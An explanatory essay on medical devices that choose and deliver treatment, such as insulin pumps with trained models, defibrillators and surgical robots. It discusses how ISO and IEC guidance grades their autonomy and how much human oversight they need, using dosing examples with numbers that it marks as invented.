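# Medical devices that choose and deliver treatment, and how much human oversight they need

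## What changes when a device chooses and delivers a treatment

Most medical devices carry out a treatment that a person has chosen. A nurse sets the rate on an infusion pump, and the pump keeps to it. A smaller group also does some of the choosing. An insulin pump can work out a dose from a glucose reading and deliver it, and a breathing machine can raise its pressure when a sleeper's airway starts to close. Older devices of this kind follow fixed formulas. Manufacturers can now replace those formulas with software that has learned from patient data, and regulators, clinicians and manufacturers disagree about how much a person should still have to do when a device uses such software.

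The final draft of *Medical devices* (ISO/TS 24971-2, 2026), guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on the risks of machine learning, states that medical devices based on artificial intelligence can generate treatment options, use a trained model to select the best one, and then carry it out. A trained model is one whose parameters are learned from data instead of written by a programmer. These steps may need less action from the user, or none, and the draft concludes, "Therefore, human oversight is critical for their safe application." Voting on the draft ran from February to May 2026, and ISO published the specification in June. It does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it does not cover a chatbot that recommends doses.

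That "therefore" needs more justification, because someone who presses fewer buttons may be watching the treatment more closely than before, or may be asleep. For safety purposes, human oversight is a person's real ability to understand what the device is doing, notice a fault, and change or stop the treatment. Reduced user action means only that a person takes fewer steps before treatment arrives. The drafters presumably linked the two because they often occur together, but a device can reduce user action without reducing oversight.

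### Four functions on one pump

ISO's drafters refer readers to an older document for the idea of autonomy, the International Electrotechnical Commission's technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC/TR 60601-4-1, 2017). It divides a device's work into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting an option and executing it. *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025), which deals with robots that steer instruments through blood vessels, describes monitoring as gathering the information needed to assess the state of the system, generating as forming possible actions from that information, selecting as deciding on one of them, and executing as carrying it out. The degree of autonomy rises from 0 for a wholly manual system to 1 for full autonomy as the device does more of this work and the operator does less. The operator is the person handling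 the device, who may be a clinician, a carer or the patient.

Treatment with an insulin pump and a glucose sensor can involve all four tasks. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which does most of its damage over years, while too much can cause a severe low, with confusion, a seizure or unconsciousness within hours. The sensor sits under the skin and does the monitoring by taking a reading every few minutes. Generating means working out the possible doses at that moment, selecting means choosing one of them, and executing means pumping the insulin into the body through a thin tube.

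The four functions need not pass to the device together. With a finger-prick meter and a plain pump, the user monitors, generates options and selects one, and the pump only executes. Adding a sensor shifts most of the monitoring to the device and leaves the other functions where they were. Surgical robots divide the work differently. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) describes a design in which the robot proposes fine movements, tracks tissue and tools, and performs small manoeuvres inside safety limits, while the surgeon chooses what to do next. The robot may also select, but only among small movements within limits that people have approved in advance.

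### A dose from a formula and a dose from a model

Every number in this example is invented, and nobody should dose from it.

A woman is about to eat a dinner with 60 grams of carbohydrate. Her sensor reads 10.0 mmol/L (180 mg/dL), which is on the high side. Her pump contains a conventional dose calculator with three settings that her clinician chose: one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, one further unit for every 2.0 mmol/L above target, and a target of 6.0. The calculator does this sum:

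dose = 60 ÷ 10 + (10.0 − 6.0) ÷ 2.0 = 6 + 2 = 8 units

A real calculator would also subtract insulin still at work from earlier doses, but this example assumes there is none. The screen shows 8 units. She can check the arithmetic by hand. She went running this afternoon, which tends to make insulin act more strongly, so she may cut the dose to 7 before she presses the button. The sensor monitors, the calculator generates only one option, she selects by accepting, changing or refusing it, and the pump executes.

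Now suppose a trained model replaces the calculator. It has learned from months of her records and from those of many other people. For each of three candidate doses, it forecasts her glucose three hours after the meal, along with the chance that she will be low (under 3.9 mmol/L) and the chance that she will be high (over 10.0). The designers have programmed the pump to give each dose five penalty points for every percentage point of risk of a low and one for every percentage point of risk of a high, and to choose the dose with the lowest total.

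| Candidate dose | Forecast glucose | Chance of a low | Chance of a high | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 9.6 mmol/L | 1% | 45% | 5 × 1 + 45 = 50 |
| 6.5 units | 7.6 mmol/L | 3% | 22% | 5 × 3 + 22 = 37 |
| 8 units | 5.7 mmol/L | 14% | 6% | 5 × 14 + 6 = 76 |

The pump delivers 6.5 units. She confirms nothing, and unless she looks at the screen she may not know what the dose was.

The formula's answer, 8 units, ranked last. The model may have detected the run in her heart-rate data, or it may have picked up an accidental pattern in the training records that has nothing to do with her. The screen shows "6.5 units" in either case. She can no longer check the dose by hand, because the forecasts depend on a large number of learned parameters and can't be reproduced with a short sum.

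Part of the selection rule is still a human decision. The designers chose to count a low five times as heavily as a high. If the two counted equally, the penalties would be 46, 25 and 20, and the pump would give 8 units. It gives 6.5 units only when the weight on a low is between about 1.5 and 11.5, and above that it gives 5. A woman who lives alone and dreads a low at night might well want a weight of 12, but the designers set the weight without knowing her preference.

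### What is new here and what is old

The second pump differs from the first in three ways. It selects treatment using forecasts it has learned to make, its reasons may be opaque, and its rule may change after the device reaches the patient. *Machine Learning AI in Medical Devices* (2020), a white paper from AAMI, an American association for health technology, and BSI, the British national standards body, argues that these three features together turn a device from a tool under a clinician's direction into something that can make clinical judgements about treatment.

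According to the ISO draft, even well-trained clinicians can have difficulty understanding the rationale of such a system, and people without specialist knowledge certainly will. People usually propose explainability as the remedy, but the draft defines it modestly. A system is explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. A note adds that this answers the question "Why?" without arguing that the action was the best one. The pump could therefore meet the definition by displaying "smaller dose because of exercise today", even if the dose was wrong.

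Some medical devices have long delivered treatment without asking anyone. AAMI and BSI point out that portable defibrillators evaluate the heart's waveform, determine whether a shock is needed and can then deliver one. Closed-loop devices, which measure a bodily variable and adjust treatment to keep it near a target, have also worked for decades without a person approving each adjustment. IEC's working group began with medical robots and expected a degree of autonomy to set them apart, but found that plenty of standardised equipment already had one. The group's report uses the automated external defibrillator as a worked example, and an annex shows how closed-loop control can be used in any of the four functions.

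According to the white paper, defibrillators worry people less because they apply clinical protocols that researchers have already validated. The rule is static, the device does not write or alter it, and the same waveform produces the same response. Clinicians and regulators approve the rule once, before any emergency, and no one has to approve it again during treatment. When the rule is learned, advance approval is harder because there may be no version a clinician can read, only a record of how the model performed on test cases.

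### Fixed rules, locked models and continuous learning

"AI" covers devices that work very differently, and in their white paper AAMI and BSI sort them by where their rules come from and whether those rules change. A rule-based device follows fixed rules written by its designers, often as a decision tree, and its logic is usually clear and reproducible. A locked model has learned from data and stays the same until its maker updates it. AAMI and BSI insist that locking does not make a learned model rule-based, even after outside validation, because the model still does not rest on established medical rules. A device with continuous learning keeps changing. It tests its assumptions against new patient data and modifies its algorithms when it finds an apparent improvement.

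In the dinner example, the rule-based calculator always gives 8 units for this meal and reading unless someone changes the settings. The locked model gives 6.5 units until its next update, as long as its other inputs stay the same. Suppose instead that the model learns continuously, and that after a month its estimate of how strongly insulin works in this woman has fallen. For 8 units, it now forecasts a 5% chance of a low and a 16% chance of a high, a penalty of 41. For 6.5 units, the chances are 1% and 42%, a penalty of 47, so the pump gives 8 units. That may be the right dose, but it is almost a quarter higher than before for the same dinner and reading. Nobody told the pump to change the dose, and the model it now uses is different from the one tested in spring.

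The line between locked and learning models is less clear than the names suggest. COCIR, the European trade body for makers of imaging, electromedical and health IT equipment, notes in *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (2021) that a locked model generally, but not always, returns the same output for the same input. Some locked models contain an element of chance, and some let the user adjust the trade-off between one kind of error and another. A learning device can also give the user such a choice. COCIR describes a model that calculates medication for Parkinson's disease and adapts to the patient's illness over months and years. On a given day, the patient may choose a lower dose and accept more tremor in order to think more clearly. Other models change in discrete steps, when a hospital retrains them on local data within limits the maker has set.

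COCIR also distinguishes control over what a device learns from control over what it does to a patient. A continuously learning pump may update itself every night with no one reviewing the update, but still have a stop button that its user can reach. Another pump may use a locked model and dose a sleeping patient with nobody watching, even though engineers examined every update for weeks. Either pump could be described as having "a human in the loop", so a patient would learn little from that phrase about which protection she has.

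### Less to do, and less oversight

COCIR lists three requirements for an operator to be able to intervene: situational awareness, enough time, and a means of intervening. Situational awareness means that the operator knows the present state of the patient and the device, and what will happen next. Judged by these requirements, there are real devices with good oversight and real devices with poor oversight, both among those that need much user action and among those that need little.

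In much of what people call robotic surgery, the robot does a great deal but is well overseen. *Surgery 4.0* explains that the usual surgical robot is a remote manipulator, which passes on the surgeon's hand movements while she controls the whole operation. She sees the tissue, knows what she intends, and can stop the robot by keeping her hands still.

In laser surgery to correct eyesight, the surgeon does little during the treatment itself but still has good oversight. She sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, then supervises in real time as the lasers follow a programmed sequence to cut the flap and reshape the cornea. She knows the plan because she set it, and she is attending to only one patient and one machine. She can halt the sequence, but she cannot correct it pulse by pulse. For an AI-based robot in eye surgery, COCIR goes further and suggests that it may be safer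 to take the person out of the loop, because human decisions and perception are not good enough for the task, and to rely on continuous oversight and later review of results.

A bystander who uses an automated external defibrillator in a railway station does much of the work but provides almost no oversight. With the common semi-automatic type, the bystander bares the patient's chest, attaches two pads, tells everyone to stand clear and presses the shock button when a recorded voice gives the instruction. The bystander could refuse to press it, but cannot read a heart rhythm and so cannot tell a correct instruction from a mistaken one. Few people would remove the defibrillator for that reason. They rely on the testing of the rule that determines when the device advises a shock, and on the fact that a person whose heart has stopped pumping has little to lose.

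An automatic airway-pressure machine for sleep apnoea takes small actions under poor oversight. Throughout the night, it raises the pressure just enough to restore normal breathing, then lowers it again. The patient is asleep, so she is unlikely to notice a fault. People also accept this arrangement, probably because the wrong pressure for part of a night usually does modest harm.

A single grade of autonomy would miss most of this. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the work can go on without input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. A label such as "high autonomy" leaves out the last item, which matters because autonomy can change the operator's role. IEC's report lists a shift from hands-on work towards supervision among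 the reasons for giving a device more autonomy. It also warns that airlines often introduced automation to control risk, and that investigators later found it to be a major contributor to fatal accidents.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI describe three arrangements for human oversight, and people who write about medical devices have adopted the terms. With a person in the loop, the device waits for approval of each treatment. With a person on the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. A person or institution in command decides whether, when and within what limits the device is used.

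A person is in the loop when they press "confirm" before each dose from the insulin pump. A father is on the loop when his daughter's pump doses automatically while he follows her glucose on his phone and can go to her room to suspend the pump. The diabetes clinic is in command when it decides that the child may use the automatic mode, caps the size of a single dose, and tells the family to switch to manual mode during a stomach illness. One pump can have all three kinds of oversight at different times, or only the clinic's early decision.

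People use these terms more loosely than the definitions allow. COCIR counts an emergency stop as having a person in the loop, where a stricter reader would put that person on the loop. Approval can also involve more or less choice, as two levels in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* show. At level 3, the robot proposes several strategies, and the surgeon selects one or revises it. At level 4, the robot selects the best plan, subject to the surgeon's approval. Both surgeons are in the loop, but only the one at level 3 necessarily sees the alternatives. Similarly, if the pump showed its user the whole table of three doses and penalties, her confirmation would mean something different from a tap on "6.5 units". The tap also allows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

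### Three views of adequate oversight

One view is that oversight should increase with the device's autonomy and with the harm a mistake could do. On this view, the airway machine may run unwatched through the night, but an insulin pump that can cause severely low blood sugar needs dose limits, alarms and someone to respond to them.

A stricter view is that someone must be able to understand and override the device at the time of treatment. An opaque model does not meet this requirement, no matter how good its average results are, and adding a confirm button does not change that. People who hold this view would accept a somewhat worse dose from a rule that the patient can check.

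Others would let the device act alone within limits that its maker has tested. People would stay in charge by setting the limits before use and reviewing the results afterwards, but nobody would have to watch each dose. They argue that the person overseeing the device, such as a tired parent at three in the morning, is sometimes the least reliable part of the system.

These views differ on four questions. The first is whether patients do better when the device chooses. If they do much better, each confirmation that delays a good dose does some harm, and supporters of the stricter view have to justify that harm. If they don't, there is little reason to give up doses that a person can check on a napkin. The second is whether a person can notice a wrong choice in time. Anyone who relies on a human override needs this to be true for ordinary users under ordinary conditions. The third is whether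 a trained model's choices can be tested and limited beforehand. The case for letting devices act alone depends on this, and continuous learning makes it harder. The fourth is who is responsible for a wrong treatment. Suppose the 6.5 units send the woman to hospital. The maker trained the model, the clinic switched on the automatic mode, and she entered the grams of carbohydrate. Each of the three views divides responsibility among them differently.

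## The case for matching oversight to autonomy and risk

The committees that write standards for medical devices mostly hold that oversight should increase with a device's autonomy and with the harm a mistake could do. Much of their case is that a single fixed rule would work badly. Suppose the law required a person to approve every treatment before a device delivered it. The bystander with the defibrillator would satisfy that rule by pressing the shock button, but would add almost nothing to the patient's safety. The sleep apnoea machine changes its pressure throughout the night, and waking the patient to approve each change would defeat the purpose of the treatment. A ban on approval steps would also work badly, because a surgeon who studies a robot's plan for two minutes may well catch a mistake in it.

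The standards writers therefore treat autonomy as a matter of degree. More autonomy can make a treatment safer or more dangerous, depending on the device, the patient and the operator. They leave the amount of supervision to be decided through two processes that manufacturers already follow, risk management and usability engineering. In risk management, the manufacturer works out what could go wrong and reduces the danger. In usability engineering, it designs the device around what users can do and then tests whether they can use it.

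### From care robots to a degree of autonomy

IEC's technical report on autonomy grew out of work on non-medical robots. In October 2006, an ISO group began working on personal care robots, which operate outside factories, and its members soon saw that medical robots would need attention too. According to IEC, the later steps included a study group with experts from nine countries, a proposal for joint work, and a first joint meeting in Los Angeles in June 2011. The report appeared in May 2017.

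The joint group started from the robotics definition of autonomy, which is a machine's ability to do its work based on its current state and what it senses, without human intervention. Its members found that ordinary medical equipment could also have a degree of autonomy, so they could not use autonomy to distinguish robots from other equipment, even though every medical robot has some. This broader scope probably made the concept more useful, because a scale that covers both a breathing machine and a surgical arm lets a manufacturer ask the same questions about each.

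Robotics standards had used the term "degree of autonomy" since 1994, but nobody defined it properly until the IEC did, according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022). The definition quoted in the paper gives little detail. It calls degree of autonomy a taxonomy based on the properties and capabilities of the equipment "related to autonomy". Most of the content comes from the four functions of monitoring, generating options, selecting and executing.

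IEC also advises on how to use "automatic" and "autonomous." It defines "automatic" capabilities as ones that, under specified conditions, function without operator intervention. That is close to the definition of autonomy with the sensing left out, and manufacturers already apply the word to many kinds of function, so IEC recommends not using it for degrees of autonomy. A clinic that sees "automatic mode" in the brochures for two insulin pumps, for example, can't tell whether either pump chooses the dose. IEC reserves "autonomous" for full autonomy and asks people to use it with care, because in ordinary speech it can mean a high but unspecified degree of autonomy. One of the group's annexes lists inconsistencies among existing equipment standards, which is further evidence of the confusion.

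The four functions probably come from human factors research. In 1999, Mica Endsley and David Kaber divided the work shared by people and computers into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and they built a ten-level scale by varying who did each. IEC's list is the same except that it uses "execute" instead of "implement". IEC's descriptive scale may have the same origin. The contents list doesn't show whether either was borrowed, and the only earlier framework it names is ALFUS, in the title of a figure.

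A working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed ALFUS to describe the autonomy of uncrewed vehicles and sensors. Nagy and Haidegger explain that it scores a system from 1 to 10 on three separate axes: independence from humans, complexity of the environment, and complexity of the mission. They keep these axes separate when they adapt the framework to surgery. On independence alone, a robot that stitches a silicone training pad without help would score the same as one that stitches living tissue without help, even though living tissue moves and bleeds, and a failure there could kill someone.

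### Three ways to grade a device

IEC sells the 80-page report and offers a free preview with the introduction and contents list. The titles in that list suggest that IEC presents three classification methods as examples rather than requirements. The descriptive method sorts devices into categories described in words. The binary method, judging by its name, gives yes-or-no answers. The weighted method has a separate chart for each of the four functions, so it presumably grades how much of each function the device performs.

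Six examples then apply the methods to equipment: a powered exoskeleton for the legs, a machine that reshapes bone, a surgical system that exchanges instruments, a remotely controlled surgical robot, image-guided radiotherapy and the automated external defibrillator. The headings in each example start with a description of the procedure, followed by a classification and then the effect on risk management.

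In image-guided radiotherapy, the machine takes images of the patient around the time of treatment so that staff can aim the beam at where the tumour is that day. IEC classifies this equipment by both the descriptive and the binary method, and it is the only one of the six examples with a heading for a risk analysis at each level of autonomy. A radiographer might compare today's image with the planning image and move the couch herself, or software might calculate the shift and either ask her to accept it or move the couch without asking. The software may measure more precisely than she does, but if it lines the patient up on the wrong vertebra, she will catch the mistake only if she still looks at the images. More autonomy here lowers the risk of imprecise alignment but raises the risk that an error goes unnoticed, so the manufacturer has to repeat the analysis at each level to see which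 change is larger.

IEC uses the descriptive method for the defibrillator. The table may compare several kinds, since its title refers to external defibrillators in general. A clinician using a manual model on a hospital ward reads the rhythm and decides whether to shock. The semi-automatic model common in public places makes that decision and prompts someone to press the button. A fully automatic model warns people to stand clear and then delivers the shock itself.

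### Four devices and sixteen patterns

Grading each of the four functions yes or no gives 16 possible patterns. The table grades four devices this way. The grades are illustrative and are not IEC's.

| Device | Monitor | Generate | Select | Execute | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual infusion pump | no | no | no | yes | 0001 |
| Semi-automatic defibrillator | yes | yes | yes | no | 1110 |
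| Fully automatic defibrillator | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1111 |
| Insulin pump with a trained model | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1111 |

Several of these cells are disputable. Many infusion pumps check their own tubing for air and blockages but don't check the patient, so the answer under "monitor" depends on what the device is supposed to monitor. A defibrillator has only two options, shock or no shock, and its designers arguably generated both in advance. The semi-automatic model charges itself and delivers the current, with just one button press from the bystander, so a "no" under "execute" overstates its dependence on the bystander. A weighted method could give it 0.8 for that function, but engineers might well disagree about the number.

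Reducing a pattern to one number loses more information. If an engineer counts the yeses, the 16 patterns shrink to five possible scores, and six different patterns share a score of two. If the insulin pump had a confirm button that let the user accept or refuse each dose, its pattern would change to 1101, which has three yeses, as many as the semi-automatic defibrillator. But the pump user would have to judge whether each dose is right, while the bystander using the defibrillator only has to press a button when told.

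Even the full pattern does not distinguish the last two rows of the table. A defibrillator acts a few times in one emergency, on a person who will almost certainly die without help, while the insulin pump acts all day, for years, on someone who is mostly well. If the pump recalculates the dose every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day and about 105,000 a year. If one decision in 10,000 were bad, each user would get about ten bad decisions a year. Most might do no harm, but the manufacturer would need some way to catch the harmful ones. The pattern also doesn't record that the defibrillator follows a fixed rule and the pump a learned one, which affects how much anyone can know in advance about each device's decisions.

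### Whether there is time to step in

The pattern also leaves out time. IEC's usability headings include the operator's situation awareness, reaction time, sensory input and response, and ability to detect malfunctions in equipment with a higher degree of autonomy. These cover most of what a person needs to intervene, and none can be inferred from the yes-or-no grades.

Nagy and Haidegger divide situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the surroundings, understanding the present situation, and projecting what will happen next. A father who sees his daughter's glucose reading of 6.1 on his phone has perceived it. To understand it, he has to know that her pump gave a large dose of insulin an hour ago. To predict what comes next, he needs some idea of how much of that insulin has yet to act. An app that shows only the current reading supports the first level, and he has to guess the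 rest.

Patients differ in what they can see, hear and feel, which affects whether they notice a device's signals. Diabetes can damage the nerves and the eyes, so some of the people who most need a vibrating alarm or a small screen will miss the signal. IEC has an annex on patient characteristics that affect safety, which covers children, sensory, physical and cognitive abilities, and variability in the body's signals. Two patients with the same pump can therefore need different oversight.

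A plausible but wrong dose is much harder to detect than a fault that stops the device and displays an error. Without a signal, even a fast operator can't react. The last draft of ISO's guidance on machine learning tells manufacturers to include such "silent" failures when they evaluate the overall remaining risk, because these failures may never be discovered.

A short sum with invented numbers shows how these things combine. A woman goes to bed with a glucose of 8.0 mmol/L after her pump has delivered too much insulin, and her glucose falls by 0.05 mmol/L a minute. It will cross 3.9, where the low range begins, after 82 minutes. The alarm threshold is 5.0, which she reaches after 60 minutes, so she seems to have 22 minutes left. But the sensor runs 10 minutes behind her blood, she takes 5 minutes to wake and find her glucose tablets, and the tablets take 15 minutes to work:

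time needed = 10 + 5 + 15 = 30 minutes

time available = (5.0 − 3.9) ÷ 0.05 = 22 minutes

Her glucose goes low before the tablets help. If the manufacturer raises the alarm threshold to 6.0, she has 42 minutes, 12 more than she needs. The pump's pattern is 1111 in both cases. Pressing "stop" would not have helped in either case, because the insulin was already under her skin. With the higher threshold, the pump will also wake her needlessly on the many ordinary nights when her glucose passes 6.0.

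In surgery, greater autonomy shifts part of this burden to the robot. Where a robot automates single tasks, Nagy and Haidegger regard the surgeon's supervision as essential, because she has to recognise and resolve adverse events. From the next level, supervised autonomy, the robot has to recognise unexpected events itself and either deal with them or ask the surgeon to take over, so its reaction time becomes important. If a manufacturer raises the level of autonomy without improving the robot's ability to detect trouble, neither the robot nor the surgeon will reliably catch it.

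### Automation as a safety measure and as a hazard

IEC lists nine reasons for giving a device more autonomy, including faster reactions, more consistent procedures, the ability to handle more complex data and lower overall risk. To balance that list, it warns about automation in airliners. It concludes that manufacturers should learn from other industries, describe a device's degree of autonomy, and understand how that autonomy could unintentionally raise risk.

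The aviation accidents in IEC's introduction show that a manufacturer can't count a function as a safety feature merely because it takes a task away from a person. They don't show whether automation made flying more dangerous on balance, because the introduction cites a single reference for them and gives no accident rates. Automation may have prevented many crashes for every one it contributed to.

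Human oversight can itself create risk. ISO 14971, the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has a separate step for risks that arise from risk control measures. A confirm button on an insulin pump is such a measure. It may prevent an overdose, but if the user sleeps through a confirmation request at night, she gets no insulin and her glucose rises until morning. People who want a human check on each dose don't always count that harm, but a manufacturer who follows ISO 14971 has to count it along with the harm from unchecked doses.

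The joint group examined existing standards and decided that those on electrical equipment, risk management, usability and software gave appropriate general requirements. It conceded that equipment standards did not fully address higher degrees of autonomy, but judged the field too new and fast-moving for a general standard.

IEC describes its report as informative, so it has no binding force. The report sets no required level of oversight for any grade, and IEC rules out using it as the basis for a testing procedure or a template for test protocols, so a manufacturer can't pass or fail it. IEC's catalogue gives a stability date of 2028, when the committee will reconfirm, withdraw, replace or amend the text.

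### How "autonomy" changed its meaning

IEC's idea of autonomy as a share of four functions later merged with an idea from AAMI and BSI discussions of machine learning, that continuous learning systems can change their output. In 2019, *The emergence of artificial intelligence and machine learning algorithms in healthcare*, by Rowley, Turpin and Walton, reported on workshops that the two bodies had held in London and Washington. It still listed the level of autonomy and the ability to change output as separate new challenges. Workshop participants worried about AI that could treat patients unsupervised, and they suggested conditional licences and a declared, locked-down version each time a learning system changed.

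Rowley and colleagues accept that autonomy is closely linked to risk, but they also conclude from the workshops that it should not be the only criterion for sorting AI systems, which is a reason for caution in setting oversight by grade. They suggest adding complexity, impacts and benefits, and the clinical situation.

A year later, in their 2020 white paper, AAMI and BSI merged the two challenges when they described autonomy as the potential of some systems to change their processes and outputs without direct clinical oversight or traditional validation. In this sense, an autonomous device is one that can change its own rule. BSI and AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), the guide that ISO's drafters later used as a starting point, kept this meaning. It describes systems that may change how they work and what they produce as they learn,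 with little or no supervision by a clinician.

ISO's draft of August 2025 cites the 2020 white paper for its list of differences between AI devices and traditional ones. Its description of autonomy differs from the white paper's and covers generating, selecting and executing treatment, for which it cites IEC's report. In 2023, BSI and AAMI wrote of reduced clinician oversight. ISO's draft keeps the idea of a reduction but applies it to "direct user action", and requires oversight to remain.

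The two meanings of "autonomy" can give opposite answers about the same device. An insulin pump with a locked model that doses a child all night while nobody watches has no autonomy by the 2020 definition, because it never changes its own rule, but it has a great deal by ISO's. A program that retrains itself every evening and suggests doses for a doctor to approve and give is autonomous in the 2020 sense but only slightly so in ISO's. The pump needs someone or something to catch a bad dose at night, and the program needs someone to check what it has learned. A manufacturer who reads "autonomy" in the wrong sense could put its effort into the wrong safeguard.

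ISO's choice seems better because it treats changes to the model as a separate matter, though the separation may not be complete. *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the testing and certification organisation NSF, describes six levels of autonomy in the published Annex D, from Level 0 (manual support) to Level 5 (full autonomy with continuous learning), alongside IEC's four functions. If Level 5 requires continuous learning, it is unclear where a pump belongs if it performs all four functions without supervision but has a locked model.

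### What ISO published in June 2026

ISO needed two ballots to finish the specification. The first ran from August to November 2025. ISO published the specification on 17 June 2026, after the second ballot, according to a catalogue entry.

Between the ballots, the drafters changed the sentence on oversight. ISO's 2025 text said that devices performed these steps with little or no user action, "but only with human oversight". That description was doubtful, because fully automatic defibrillators and sleep apnoea machines already treated people without anyone overseeing them at the time. The 2026 draft dropped the "only" and called oversight critical for safe application, which is easier to defend because it allows for different forms of oversight. Neither version creates a duty, because both appear in the introduction to a guidance document that adds no requirements to ISO 14971.

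In the main text, ISO's drafters note that machine learning and autonomy can improve patient management, but that a high level of autonomy can reduce situational awareness. They refer manufacturers to Annex D and IEC's report for evaluating autonomy. Annex D is only about two pages long in the draft, so it is unlikely to cover many devices in detail.

NSF calls the specification's exclusion of large language models and generative AI self-contradictory, because the specification defines its subject as machine learning models trained on data, which includes both. The exclusion is harder to apply to hybrid devices, such as an image cleaner built on a generative network or a language model that can answer only with one of a few fixed labels. Manufacturers have to decide for themselves whether such a device is excluded and justify the decision in their risk files.

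The exclusion could matter for oversight in a way that NSF doesn't mention. An insulin pump might use an ordinary trained model to set the dose and a language model to write the on-screen explanation. Read literally, the scope excludes the whole pump because it uses a language model. If the manufacturer argues that only the explanation is excluded, the guidance covers the dose but not the text that the user relies on to check it. ISO 14971 applies either way, but the manufacturer has less help in applying it.

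### Where a watchful operator ranks among risk controls

Under ISO 14971, manufacturers must consider ways to reduce a risk in this order of priority: inherently safe design, protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and information for safety, with training where appropriate. An insulin pump illustrates the reasoning. A hard limit on the size of each dose works whether or not the user is awake. An alarm with a button to suspend delivery works if the user hears it and responds in time. A line in the manual advising the user to check her glucose before bed works only if she has read it and remembers it at bedtime.

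ISO's draft applies this order to machine learning and gives human oversight "with intervention mechanisms" as an example of a protective measure. Oversight therefore ranks below design choices such as selecting the model, checking the training data, and using entry fields that accept only realistic values. A manufacturer who could prevent a hazard by design should consider doing so before relying on an operator to catch it. Because the example includes intervention mechanisms, oversight by a person who can see a fault but has no means of acting on it would not qualify as a protective measure, and telling someone to be vigilant would count only as information.

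This ranking gives some support to letting devices act alone within tested limits, since it puts those limits ahead of human oversight. It is also in some tension with the introduction's claim that human oversight is critical, but the two are compatible if oversight handles the risk that design has failed to remove. With a trained model, that remaining risk may be large, because a designer can cap a dose but can't readily ensure that every dose below the cap is right for the patient.

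The draft lists the hand-off, in which the device passes control to the user, and instructions for maintaining users' skills as examples of information for safety. That seems a low level of risk control for such a dangerous moment. If a pump stops controlling treatment at three in the morning, a half-awake user has to deal with a problem the pump could not solve, and written instructions won't help her much. Good hand-offs also depend on design: a warning before control passes, a summary of what the device has just done, and a safe default if nobody responds. The draft's examples don't prevent a manufacturer from providing all of these, but a hurried reader could conclude that written instructions are enough.

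Closed-loop devices have their own standard, IEC 60601-1-10, which unlike the technical report contains requirements. These devices don't wait for approval of each adjustment, so the standard concentrates on how the manufacturer analyses, designs, verifies and validates the controller. It also covers the fallback mode, the safe state or simpler treatment a device switches to when it cannot continue normally. If the glucose sensor fails, for example, an insulin pump might return to a fixed background rate that a clinician set in advance. The pump can make this switch overnight without human action, but someone should find out about it by morning.

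### A grade does not say how much oversight is enough

A grade of 1111 or Level 4 describes what a pump does, which may not satisfy people who have to buy or approve these devices. A hospital can't work out from the grade how many patients one nurse can watch, and a parent can't work out whether she may sleep. Two devices with the same grade can need very different supervision, as the defibrillator and the insulin pump do, so no table could correctly convert grades into amounts of oversight.

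Defenders of the standards would agree, and reply that the grade was only ever one input and that the risk analysis determines how much oversight is needed. For the pump, the manufacturer identifies the hazard of too much insulin at night and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It reduces the risk by design as far as it can, adds alarms and a way to suspend delivery, and tests whether users can do the tasks left to them. Oversight is sufficient when the remaining risk is acceptable with the people who will actually use the device. ISO's draft supports the last part of this reply by suggesting usability evaluation as a way to verify that an intervention feature works. A manufacturer who follows that suggestion has to watch people try to use the override, rather than only show that the device has one.

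This answers the objection in principle but leaves open who decides what risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer's top management to define the policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies could build the same pump, measure the same risk and reach different conclusions about whether someone must stay awake, even if both followed the process. A regulator may disagree with one of them, but the standards contain no figure it could cite. NSF similarly complains that the new specification identifies what manufacturers should worry about, but rarely how much or how to measure it.

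Two of the draft's provisions limit this freedom a little. Manufacturers should set the acceptance criteria for a device's performance at the start, so that test results can't influence them. Where nobody can estimate the probability of harm, which the drafters say can happen with machine learning, the manufacturer should judge the risk by severity alone. For an insulin pump the worst outcome is death, so a company can't excuse weak safeguards by guessing that its model will seldom fail. The second provision may be too blunt for a defibrillator, where a failure can also be fatal but doing without the device is usually worse. The argument for a defibrillator has to depend more on comparing its benefit with the remaining risk.

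A regulator could go further by asking for the figures in the bedtime example: how long the operator has after the first detectable sign of a fault, how long ordinary users take to respond, and in what share of realistic tests they succeed. IEC's headings on reaction time and detectability suggest such questions, but IEC has not set a pass mark. A manufacturer who found that 80% of users woke in time would still have to decide what to do about the other 20%.

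## The case for a person who can understand and override the device

Under the standards, a manufacturer that finds one user in five sleeping through an alarm may still judge the remaining risk acceptable. People who hold the stricter view want a competent person, at a minimum, to be able to understand what a device is doing, question it and stop it while it is treating a patient, whatever the manufacturer concludes about the risk.

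### Consent, unforeseen cases and accountability

A patient who agrees to a treatment may later change her mind. If the treatment is a tablet, she can stop taking it. An automatic insulin pump, however, may choose thousands of doses in the two years after she agrees to use it. Unless she can find out what the pump is doing and stop it, she has little way of using her right to refuse. Doctors need to understand the device too. Ebers (2024), in *AI Robotics in Healthcare*, points out that patients must give informed consent, and that professionals can't inform them properly unless the manufacturer has first been open with the professionals.

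Some of the pump's choices also depend on values, such as how much weight its designers gave to low blood sugar, and no amount of glucose data could show that this weight is right for this woman. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, separate the question of what is true from the questions of what ought to be done, who the patient is and what the evidence means in her situation. They argue that a good answer to one doesn't settle the others, so a patient could accept every forecast the model makes and still refuse the dose.

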